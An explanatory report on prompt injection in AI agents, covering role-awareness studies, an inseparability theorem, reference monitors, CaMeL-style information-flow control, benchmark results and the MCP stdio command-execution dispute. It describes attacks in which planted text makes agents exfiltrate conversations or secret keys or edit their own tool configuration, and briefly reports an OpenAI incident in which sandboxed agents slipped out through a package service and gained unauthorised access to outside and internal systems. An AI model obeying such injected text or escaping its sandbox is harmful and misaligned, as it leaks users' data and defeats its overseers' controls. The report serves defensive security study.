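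Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by memorising attack patterns rather than by perceiving roles. Their evidence that tags have a weak effect is strong, at least in the models they probed, but it doesn't establish memorisation. Conventional injections in web pages succeeded only 0% to 2% of the time on most of the six models, so something other than the tags was apparently stopping them. The models may have memorised similar attacks, or they may have a more general ability to detect requests unrelated to the task, such as a request to upload a password file when the user wanted a summary. Such an ability would work on new wordings, but it would fail when the injected request looks like part of the job, as a refund does for the retailer's assistant.

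The newest model in these attacks was GPT-5, and the probes covered only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, because a probe needs access to hidden states. OpenAI has tested newer models on forged reasoning and found the steep fall to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had already discovered that type of attack and trained against it, so the fall could mean that the model now recognises its own reasoning more reliably, or that forged reasoning has become one more familiar pattern. Role probes on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 would help to settle which explanation is right, but only OpenAI can run them.

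### A proof that training can't give a guarantee

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that the problem lies in the architecture and that no training can remove it completely. Their theorem concerns a property they call semantic-faithful control, which requires a model to make the same decisions about refusals, tool calls and writing to memory when two untrusted messages mean the same thing. A refund assistant with this property would make the same decisions whether a customer wrote that a kettle "never arrived" or "hasn't turned up".

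The proof has three steps. The first concerns provenance, meaning whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. Suppose an observer sees only the model's internal representation of the text and has to guess its source, with both sources equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of representations for trusted and untrusted text. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose every representation is either A or B. Trusted text produces A 80% of the time and untrusted text produces A 10% of the time, so the distance is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The best strategy is to guess "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for B. This is wrong for 20% of trusted text and 10% of untrusted text, or 15% on average, which equals ½(1 − 0.7).

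If the distributions overlap, their total variation distance (TV) is below 1 and nobody can recover the source perfectly from the representation. Pant and colleagues can prove the overlap for raw embeddings, because a standard model gives a word the same embedding whoever wrote it.

The second step follows how untrusted text reaches the model's decisions. Each layer's update is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, and the customer's words must have some weight in it, or the assistant couldn't read the message. The third step is that a message can be reworded or encoded in unlimited ways, while training covers a finite number of them, so correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared representations can guarantee the property.

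The theorem exempts systems that enforce the separation by construction:

- models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, which interact only through a restricted interface
- models whose attention follows fixed rules that stop untrusted text from reaching the trusted computations behind a decision
- systems in which a policy engine outside the model decides which actions to allow.

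### How much the theorem rules out

The overlap between raw embeddings doesn't prove that a model can't learn the boundary between instructions and data. In PostgreSQL's protocol, the letter O is the same byte in a command as in a customer's surname, but the engine tracks which part of the protocol each byte arrived in. Role tags provide similar information in a prompt. If the integrator's or provider's software removes forged tags, a short program could use the genuine ones to label every remaining token correctly. The model receives those tags too, and its later layers can combine each token with its context.

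The argument depends on whether a token's source can still be recovered from the later representations that produce the model's decisions. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. If a model learned to record each token's source in a separate part of its hidden state, the TV would be 1 and the formula would give an error of zero. The theorem does not rule out training such a model.

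Pant and colleagues offer a measurement in support of the assumption. They compared Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for system prompts and for users' chat messages using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is larger when two groups differ more. It rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. They read this as substantial overlap, but the statistic can't establish that, because two groups of points can lie close together, and so have a low score, even when a clean line separates them. The comparison also used different texts for the two groups, so it mixes differences in subject and style with differences in source. The role probes are much better evidence of confusion in real models because they hold the words constant, but they show how particular trained models behave and don't establish a limit on all models.

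Even when the error is above zero, the theorem doesn't give its size. A TV of 0.9 means an error of 5%, and a TV of 0.9998 means 0.01%. The error also isn't an attack success rate, because a model could misidentify the source of an instruction and still not follow it, or identify the source correctly and follow the instruction anyway.

The bigger concern for a defender is that attackers choose their text. The formula describes typical trusted and untrusted passages, but an attacker will search for untrusted text whose representation is as close as possible to that of trusted text. Pant and colleagues extend their formula to this case by replacing TV with the smallest distance an attacker can achieve on a given budget. They expect that distance to shrink as the budget grows, which would push the error towards 50%, but they say they have not proved this. The adaptive attacks of 2025 fit the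 expectation, and the recent gains against GPT-Red suggest that training can at least raise the budget an attacker needs.

The third step of the proof is sound but very general. Passing a finite number of tests doesn't guarantee how any program will behave on all other inputs, and engineers can't yet check a model's behavior on those inputs by reading the model as they would read code. This is a good reason to deny that a trained model offers a guarantee, but it doesn't prove that a working attack exists for every model.

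The property also differs from resistance to injection. A model that obeyed every injected instruction, however the attacker worded it, would satisfy the property because it would be perfectly consistent. Pant and colleagues tested two small models, and both refused the harmful requests in all five attacks. Only the length and phrasing of the replies changed, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't violate their property. The theorem therefore supports only the conclusion that training inside a conventional model can't certify the absence of injections, which is narrower than its title suggests. David C's warning that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" is about as strong and doesn't depend on the theorem.

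### Marking the source inside the model

Designers can build a source label into every token instead of relying on the model to infer the source from tags. Zverev and colleagues do this in ASIDE by rotating embeddings. They reported that models trained this way separated instructions from data much better than conventional versions without becoming less useful. The models also did better on injection benchmarks without having been trained on attacks, which is encouraging because the improvement can't come from memorising attack patterns. But benchmark scores are weak evidence that the method would resist an attacker who designs text to defeat the rotation, as the 2025 results for other defences showed.

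ASIDE doesn't seem to meet the standard set by Pant and colleagues, though they cite it as an early example of the separation that their theorem requires. They ask for a label that survives every layer and that attention can't alter, but ASIDE applies its rotation before the first layer, and the layers then mix the tokens as usual. An attacker can't forge the rotation by typing, which is an advantage over style or a plain-text claim. But the model still learns what to do with rotated tokens from a finite number of examples, so the third step of the proof also applies to ASIDE.

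Fixed attention rules could give a firmer guarantee, but they could also block text the model needs. The retailer's assistant must take the order number from the customer's message to fill in a refund call. Preventing all customer text from influencing that call would protect the assistant from injection, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing its job. A workable design would let through a few narrow items, such as an order number, and block everything else.

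Labels inside the model also can't separate sources that the integrator doesn't distinguish. The order record may contain both an employee's note and a courier's note, and because both arrive in the same tool result, even a model with perfect awareness of roles would give them equal authority. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to test whether a new design changes how a model represents roles, which would be a useful addition to success rates. An integrator that rents a model can't make any of these changes itself and has to wait for a provider to offer them.

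### What a lower rate is worth

The case for optimism is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27.0% of Gray Swan's scenarios within 15 attempts, compared with 8.5% for Astra, which was released later that summer or in early autumn. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt and 33.6% of the time within ten. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts is far lower, even allowing for changes in the benchmark. These gains reduce harm whether or not the model understands roles. They help most against attackers who send the same text to many targets and can't see how each agent responds.

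The Decoder also reports that Opus 5 blocked every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and asks whether this has solved injection for browser agents. Even with no failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate on similar ones could be about 2%. The result is for Anthropic's own software, so a retailer that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the same protection.

The pessimistic case can be made without the theorem. Each extra attempt improves an attacker's chance of success, and attacks on Opus 4.5 reached a 63% success rate after 100 attempts. Attackers can also target the weakest kind of agent or the cheapest model, or use a style of attack that training has missed. Automated attackers are improving too, and a criminal's version of GPT-Red wouldn't have to follow the scenarios that OpenAI trained against.

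Both cases are consistent with the evidence. Which one matters more depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do, as it does with false refund claims. If the retailer used Astra and received 1,000 injected emails as effective as OpenAI's test attacks, about two would work. The retailer could tolerate two wrongful refunds, but not one leak of the customer list. Willison similarly accepts that the providers' training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

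## Enforcing security outside the model

Training has made successful injections rarer, but it can't guarantee that the retailer's assistant will never follow instructions in a stranger's email. The retailer can still limit the damage, because the model only requests a refund and ordinary code pays it. A check in that code applies regardless of what led the model to make the request, and an integrator can add one without access to the model's weights.

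### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

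Hardy considers and rejects several obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its home directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put files there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and more would be added. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

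Hardy's preferred fix uses capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. Users who may not write to the billing file have no capability for it, so typing its name would not let them write to it.

The retailer's refund function is like that compiler because it uses the retailer's credentials to refund any order whose number it receives. The retailer could apply Hardy's fix by giving each conversation its own refund function, limited to that customer's orders. Customers could then no longer get refunds on strangers' orders, but they could still get the model to issue undeserved refunds on their own orders.

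Capabilities can't fix that second problem, because they rely on the program to use the right authority for each job. A compiler has separate lines of code for writing statistics and debugging output, and a programmer can attach a different capability to each. In a model, the retailer's rules and the customer's message both influence every tool call. This is why David C calls models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker who can influence the model has direct access to its tools, and to consider not using a language model if they can't accept the remaining risk.

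### Treating the model as untrusted

Operating systems routinely run programs that may be hostile. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper from May 2026, argues for handling models the same way. The model may request anything, but a reference monitor outside it checks every request to open a file, run a command, contact a server or save something for later against an explicit policy. A forbidden request that the monitor blocks is not a violation. The check doesn't depend on the reason for the request, so it covers injections, mistakes and a model pursuing its own aims.

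Many products instead rely on the model to enforce the rules, for instance by telling it never to refund a delivered order. That puts the model inside the trusted computing base (TCB), where one bad component can undo every guarantee. Christodorescu and colleagues give several reasons why a probabilistic component doesn't belong there. Attackers can look for the cases it gets wrong, however few they are. Engineers can't prove that it will always enforce the policy. Because a model works with continuous numbers internally, attackers can also use optimisation to find an input that looks harmless but causes a violation.

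A second model that checks the first has the same weaknesses. Attackers can optimise one piece of text against the agent and another against its guard, then combine them to get past both. Using a model to write the policy is also risky, even if ordinary code enforces it, because nobody has a formal statement of what the policy should say.

A monitor outside the model can be deterministic and small enough to test thoroughly, as Anderson wanted in 1972. It must also safely handle any request the model makes, just as an operating system must with a hostile program.

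### Which principles attacks have violated

The position paper and its companion by Christodorescu and colleagues examine eleven attacks on real products and record which security principles each violated. Most attacks violated more than one.

| Principle | What it requires of an agent | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data doesn't reach untrusted places | 11 |
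| Least privilege | The agent has only the access its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Every action passes a check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Outside text can't alter the trusted parts | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | Safety doesn't depend on people never slipping | 2 |

In one case, a malicious document or website planted an instruction in the "Memories" of the ChatGPT app for macOS, which store a user's preferences for later conversations. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. In another case, an instruction hidden in a code file made Claude Code read secret keys and put them into the server name in a `ping` command, which tests whether a server responds. `ping` looks up a server's name before contacting it, and this lookup sent the keys to the attacker. Claude Code asked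 for human approval before running many network commands, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted `ping`.

The counts depend on judgement. For example, the paper also lists excessive privilege as a cause in its discussion of the ChatGPT case, but doesn't count it in the table. The researchers chose the cases, and many are data thefts, which violate secure information flow almost by definition. A collection of refund frauds would give a different ranking. Still, the table is good evidence that controlling access isn't enough, since a coding agent may have a good reason to read a key but then cause harm by sending it to the wrong place.

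The paper also discusses an incident with no outside attacker. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some model-level safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared package-download service to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper argues that this sandbox was incomplete, because it blocked direct connections but let the package service make requests on the agents' behalf. It offers this explanation in response to people who conclude from such incidents that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently capable model. The diagnosis is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every indirect route before a capable agent does.

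### Reducing what the model can do

David C recommends a rule that emerged from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that reads mail from the public should therefore have no tools that the retailer wouldn't give to the public.

Under this rule, once the retailer's assistant has read a customer's email, it can look up that customer's orders and request a refund, but ordinary code or an employee has to approve it. If the prompt also includes a courier's note, the safest reading of the rule leaves the assistant only the powers that the customer and the courier share, which may be almost none. The rule is easy to audit, but an agent that reads from many sources would be able to do very little.

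Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a similar principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility.

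| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The wrong choice from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | False content in a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without powerful tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | A wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
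| Dual model | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads outside text | A false value passed back to the plan |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | False content in a planned call |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | A badly chosen query |

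Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. An attacker who plants text in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but can't add another recipient or action.

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation patterns. With an action selector, the model might only choose between sending a link to the customer's last order and pointing to the page for changing a password. That would handle many customer messages, but not a complaint that someone has to read and judge.

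### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines the dual-model and code-writing patterns and records where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL fixes a flaw in the dual-model pattern, which he had proposed two years earlier.

Suppose a user asks the system to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. In the dual-model design, the privileged model plans the steps without seeing the notes, and the quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

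CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the tools it names.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a value of a set type, such as an email address.
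4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Any value derived from another inherits its labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with that tool's policy. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

In Bob's case, the address inherits the label of the untrusted notes. The policy for sending mail requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter asks the user before sending unless the address is on an approved list. Tracking labels and restricting where labelled data may go is called information-flow control. It doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack, because it treats a genuine address from the notes the same way as a forged one.

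However, the tracking has to be complete. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich", then clears it unless a secret bank balance is high. If the balance is high, the line that clears the flag doesn't run. CaMeL's interpreter adds a label to a variable only when a line changes it, so the flag still counts as public even though it reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email that depends on the flag.

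They also found that CaMeL restarts failed programs from outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of secret information, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Specialists have known about flaws of the first kind since the 1970s, and unlike a model's errors, both kinds can be fixed at a specific place in the code.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language that closes these gaps and verified its guarantee with the proof checker Lean. The guarantee is roughly that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of what a trusted observer sees, except by stopping the program from finishing. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, so the guarantee holds without anyone having to predict the model's random outputs.

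### What the protection costs

Most measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking or travel tasks with simulated tools while some of the data it reads contains attacks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks and compared it with RANDORI, an agent written in their own language. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
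|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI, policies always on | 75% | 2 of 432 |

Even without policies, CaMeL still separates planning from reading, which is enough to stop most of these attacks. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The one successful attack on CaMeL in the table came from a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, which let whoever wrote the file control the plan.

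Turning the policies on stopped every attack but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. RANDORI avoids most of that loss in two ways. It tests and repairs its program in a simulated environment before touching real data, and it can "endorse" a particular untrusted value, accepting it for a stated purpose. It must write these endorsements into the program before it reads anything from outside. Without endorsement, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one of the other models tested and from 65% to 54% with another. The formal guarantee weakens wherever a program endorses something. There are only 16 banking tasks, so the completion rates have margins of error of roughly 19 to 27 percentage points, and RANDORI's lead over CaMeL without policies could easily be chance.

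CaMeL also substantially reduced task completion in tests on other tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that revised its text after seeing whether earlier versions had worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence. Two alternatives, Progent and ROPE, reduced it by at most 7 points. Progent restricts tool calls with a policy derived from the user's request and updated as the agent works. ROPE accepts a value for a sensitive argument only if it traces back to the user. Both resisted attacks much better than filters that look for suspicious text. One of those filters, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adapted ones, compared with 7.7% for Progent. Some of the *AutoDojo* researchers also helped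 develop ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a less favourable trade-off for CaMeL on newly generated cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with PromptArmor, which uses a model to clean incoming text, and 2.5% with CaMeL. However, CaMeL scored only 27.5% for useful work, compared with 90% for PromptArmor. Judging by the percentages, the set probably contained about 40 cases, so the security difference between the two defences would be two attacks. The difference in useful work is much too large to attribute to the small sample.

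### Agents that instruct other agents

Many products now divide work between agents, and protecting each agent separately does not fully protect the system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system from three CaMeL agents, without security policies. One queried a database, one sent notifications and the third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database. Neither the database agent nor the coordinator changed its plan. But the coordinator included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its written request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

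The fix works much like a parameterised query. An agent sends its instructions in one field and any data from tools in another, and the interpreter rejects any call that mixes them. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, running 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with the new protocol. Without any defence, the success rate varied widely between models, with 36.1% on the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and 0% on GPT-5.5.

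On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. The new protocol reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most of the failures happened because a tool's result showed that an extra step was needed, and the agent's program had no branch for it. Stronger models' programs seem to cover more of these situations, which suggests that the losses will keep shrinking as models improve.

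### What remains hard

Enforcement needs a policy, and an agent's policy is hard to write in advance because its job changes with each request. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs beforehand. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its prompt may by now contain text from strangers. Clearing the prompt is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

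Translating a request into a formal policy is difficult because people use words such as "sensitive" without defining them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that existing methods usually leave the translation to a language model and don't check the result. The monitor will then enforce any mistakes in the policy. Vague requests make this worse, because what the agent reads then determines what it does. Ma and colleagues found that adapted attacks against PIGuard succeeded 17% of the time when the user had specified everything and 54% of the time when the user had said something like "do all the tasks on my to-do list".

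Labels are also hard to keep precise. Once a model has read text from several sources, nobody can tell which of them influenced its answer, so the cautious choice is to give the answer all their labels. After a few steps, nearly everything carries every label, and the policies block most of it. CaMeL reduces the problem by giving the quarantined model small, separate jobs.

Policies also need actions with a clear meaning. A monitor can evaluate a request to refund £40 on a certain order, but a click at certain screen coordinates might log in, delete a file or buy something. For agents that work in a browser, Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages the browser sends to websites. A purchase has to be sent as a purchase request whatever the agent clicks, but desktop programs have no equivalent place to check actions.

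*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a whole computer through its screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to write branches in advance for anything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Of the 109 tasks that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on Fides, a similar system from Microsoft that consults the planner again at every step, added 29.6 times the tokens.

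An attacker can also mislead such an agent without giving it any instructions. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so it clicked on the fake one and went to a site the attacker had chosen. They tested two defenses, checking the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but versions of their attacks got past both.

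RANDORI's two failures were similar. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent carried out the user's request using false information. Information-flow control can prevent this only by refusing to let any file determine a payment, which would also block payment of genuine bills. Businesses already use other defenses against forged invoices, such as lists of approved suppliers, and an agent's payment tool can use the same lists.

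### Asking a person

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks a person to approve it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Willison makes the same argument about users who have to approve everything an agent does, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Neither source measures how often people approve harmful requests, so the size of the problem is uncertain. If an employee at the retailer approves 200 refunds a day and one in 1,000 results from an injection, a bad one will arrive about every five days, among about a thousand good ones that look much the same.

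The person may also lack the information to decide. A prompt that says only "Send this email?" doesn't show that the address came from a stranger's document. With CaMeL's labels, the interpreter can show the address and its source, and it needs to ask only when an untrusted value is about to enter a sensitive argument. People should pay more attention if they are asked less often, although stricter policies will trigger more questions.

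How well approval works also depends on which actions require it. In the Claude Code attack, no warning appeared because `ping` was exempt from approval.

### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

People buy agents so that they can give vague instructions and leave the details to the software. They lose much of that benefit if a security system makes them write policies, approve exceptions and accept more failed tasks. This objection is stronger for the newest models, because if none of 949 attacks works on an undefended GPT-5.5, a buyer may wonder why they should give up about one task in seven for protection.

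Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model. They cite a large public contest in which adaptive attackers made every frontier model fail at least sometimes. A lower completion rate may be acceptable where a single failure could expose the whole customer list.

How much usefulness these defenses sacrifice also depends heavily on the task. CaMeL does worst on open-ended tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds, and these are the tasks for which a general assistant is most useful. A business with one narrow process gives up much less. The retailer's assistant follows nearly the same steps for every missing parcel, so the retailer can write the plan and the policy once, in ordinary code, and use the model to read the complaint and draft the reply. The retailer can also limit the restrictions to dangerous tools. A badly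 worded apology does little harm, so the assistant can write to the customer freely as long as its look-up function never returns anyone else's order.

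## What providers and integrators each control, and how flaws fall between them

The retailer can put strict checks around its assistant, but it doesn't control the model or the software that runs it, which the provider owns. Problems are easiest to fix when the company that can see the cause can also change it, and that is often not the case with a rented model.

### Who can see and change each part

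The table describes an integrator that rents a model through an API.

| Part | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider |
| Training data | Provider | Provider, for later models |
| Safety filters | Provider (the integrator sees only what they block) | Provider, though the integrator can add its own |
| Serving software | Provider | Provider |
| Instructions | Both, since every request includes them | Integrator |
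| Retrieved content | Both | Whoever wrote it, though the integrator chooses what to fetch |
| Tool permissions | Integrator (the provider sees only each tool's description) | Integrator |
| Logs | Each company sees its own | Each company decides what to record |

The provider's servers process every prompt, so the provider can in principle see the retailer's instructions and the customer's message. Its contract may limit how long it keeps them and whether its staff may read them.

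Suppose the assistant refunds a kettle that the courier did deliver. The provider's log contains the prompt and a normal-looking call to the refund function. The provider doesn't know that this function pays out on any order number, that couriers can write notes in the order record, or that this refund was a mistake. The retailer knows all of this but can't find out why the model called the function. The retailer can only reword the instructions and test again, or add a check to its payment code.

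The provider could train the model to be stricter about refunds, but the same model serves many other businesses, some of which want to be generous. The change would also reach the retailer in a later snapshot, along with other changes it didn't ask for. The retailer knows its deployment but can't inspect or repair the model, so any fix to the model has to come from a provider that doesn't know the deployment.

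### How a software library differs

Suppose the retailer's website uses an open-source library to process customers' photographs of damaged goods, and a malformed photograph makes the library run an attacker's code. An engineer can trace the fault to a line of code. Once the maintainer fixes it, every business that uses the library can install the new version. If the maintainer has abandoned the library, the retailer can fix its own copy.

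In practice, it is often hard to find the right people to tell about a flaw. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the main public catalogue of software flaws, held a forum in July on the growing number of flaws that AI tools find. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to tell which products contain a faulty library. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described flaws in abandoned projects where it may be unclear who should assign an identifier. Once the right people know about a flaw, though, the repair itself is usually straightforward.

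A flaw in a model is harder to define and locate. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, points out that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. The photograph library either runs the attacker's code or doesn't, whereas a repair to a model may only make an attack succeed less often. Even a retailer that ran an open-weight model on its own servers, and so could freeze the version or retrain it, couldn't find a faulty line to correct.

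### The dispute over MCP's local commands

Some flaws in agents are in ordinary code, but companies can still disagree about who should fix them. One such disagreement arose in April 2026 over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to tools. A tool's maker publishes an MCP server, and any application with an MCP client can then use the tool. The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the standard leaves access control, approval of actions and detailed logging largely to developers.

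Some MCP servers run on another company's machines. Others run on the same machine as the client and exchange messages with it through standard input and output, the basic text channels of a program. Developers call this arrangement stdio. The client starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, such as one that launches a Python program.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, an advisory from a security company, described this as a critical flaw at the core of MCP. The sequence is simple:

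1. An application passes a command to Anthropic's software development kit (SDK), the code library that implements the protocol.
2. The SDK runs the command.
3. The SDK waits for the new program to respond as an MCP server.
4. If the program turns out to be something else, the SDK returns an error, but the command has already run.

This is harmless if the application's developer wrote the command. If a stranger can write it, the stranger can run anything the application has permission to run. OX Security found several products in which a stranger could:

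- LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who asked, and that was enough to add an MCP server. OX found more than 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet.
- Letta's website offered only remote connections, but its servers also accepted stdio. OX altered a request on its way there and ran commands on Letta's production machines.
- Flowise allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. One of the allowed programs had an option for running other commands, and OX used it.
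- Windsurf, a coding tool, let its agent edit the file that lists MCP servers. Hidden text from a malicious website could get the agent to add an entry, which Windsurf then ran without asking the user.

OX also submitted a test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it.

OX estimates that the affected software has more than 150 million downloads, with over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author built a competing security tool, attributes 73 million of the downloads to Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so the total probably counts some installations twice. The download count also overstates the number of vulnerable systems, since many applications never let an outsider choose the command. OX's tests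 on live products are much stronger evidence than its totals.

OX listed CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers for publicly known flaws, for ten products built on MCP:

| Product | Identifier | How an attacker supplies the command | Status in OX's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Through the user interface | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Through a configuration file, after logging in | Patched |
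| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Through the user interface, without logging in | Reported |
| Fay Framework | CVE-2026-30618 | Through the web interface, without logging in | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Through the user interface, with an account anyone can open | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Through the user interface, without logging in | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Through the user interface, without logging in | Reported |
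| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | By getting past a list of allowed commands | Warning |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Through prompt injection | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | By altering a request in transit | Patched |

Bisheng and Jaaz have the same identifier, so the list contains nine distinct identifiers and one of the two entries is probably a mistake. Only three of the ten products had a patch when OX published.

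### Anthropic's reply

OX had contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In the reply quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how stdio servers work and said that "this design does represent a secure default". According to OX, Anthropic considered input checking the developer's job. LangChain similarly replied that an application's author must check untrusted input, and FastMCP replied that stdio starts a program by design. Google described the problem in its Gemini command-line tool as a known issue with no fix planned soon.

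Anthropic then added a note to its security policy advising developers to use stdio with caution. It declined OX's four proposals: to run only commands declared in a manifest, to block risky programs by default, to require an explicit "dangerous mode" setting for commands that vary, and to have marketplaces verify who publishes a server.

Model Context Protocol's documentation supports Anthropic's account of the design. Its *Security Policy* says that a malicious local server can already run any code because the client has started it, and that stdio "is not a sandbox". Its *Security Best Practices* calls stdio "not inherently vulnerable" but requires applications that install local servers with one click to show the user the whole command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. A related proposal for the protocol, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, acknowledged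 that the existing specification did not address clients that run such commands silently.

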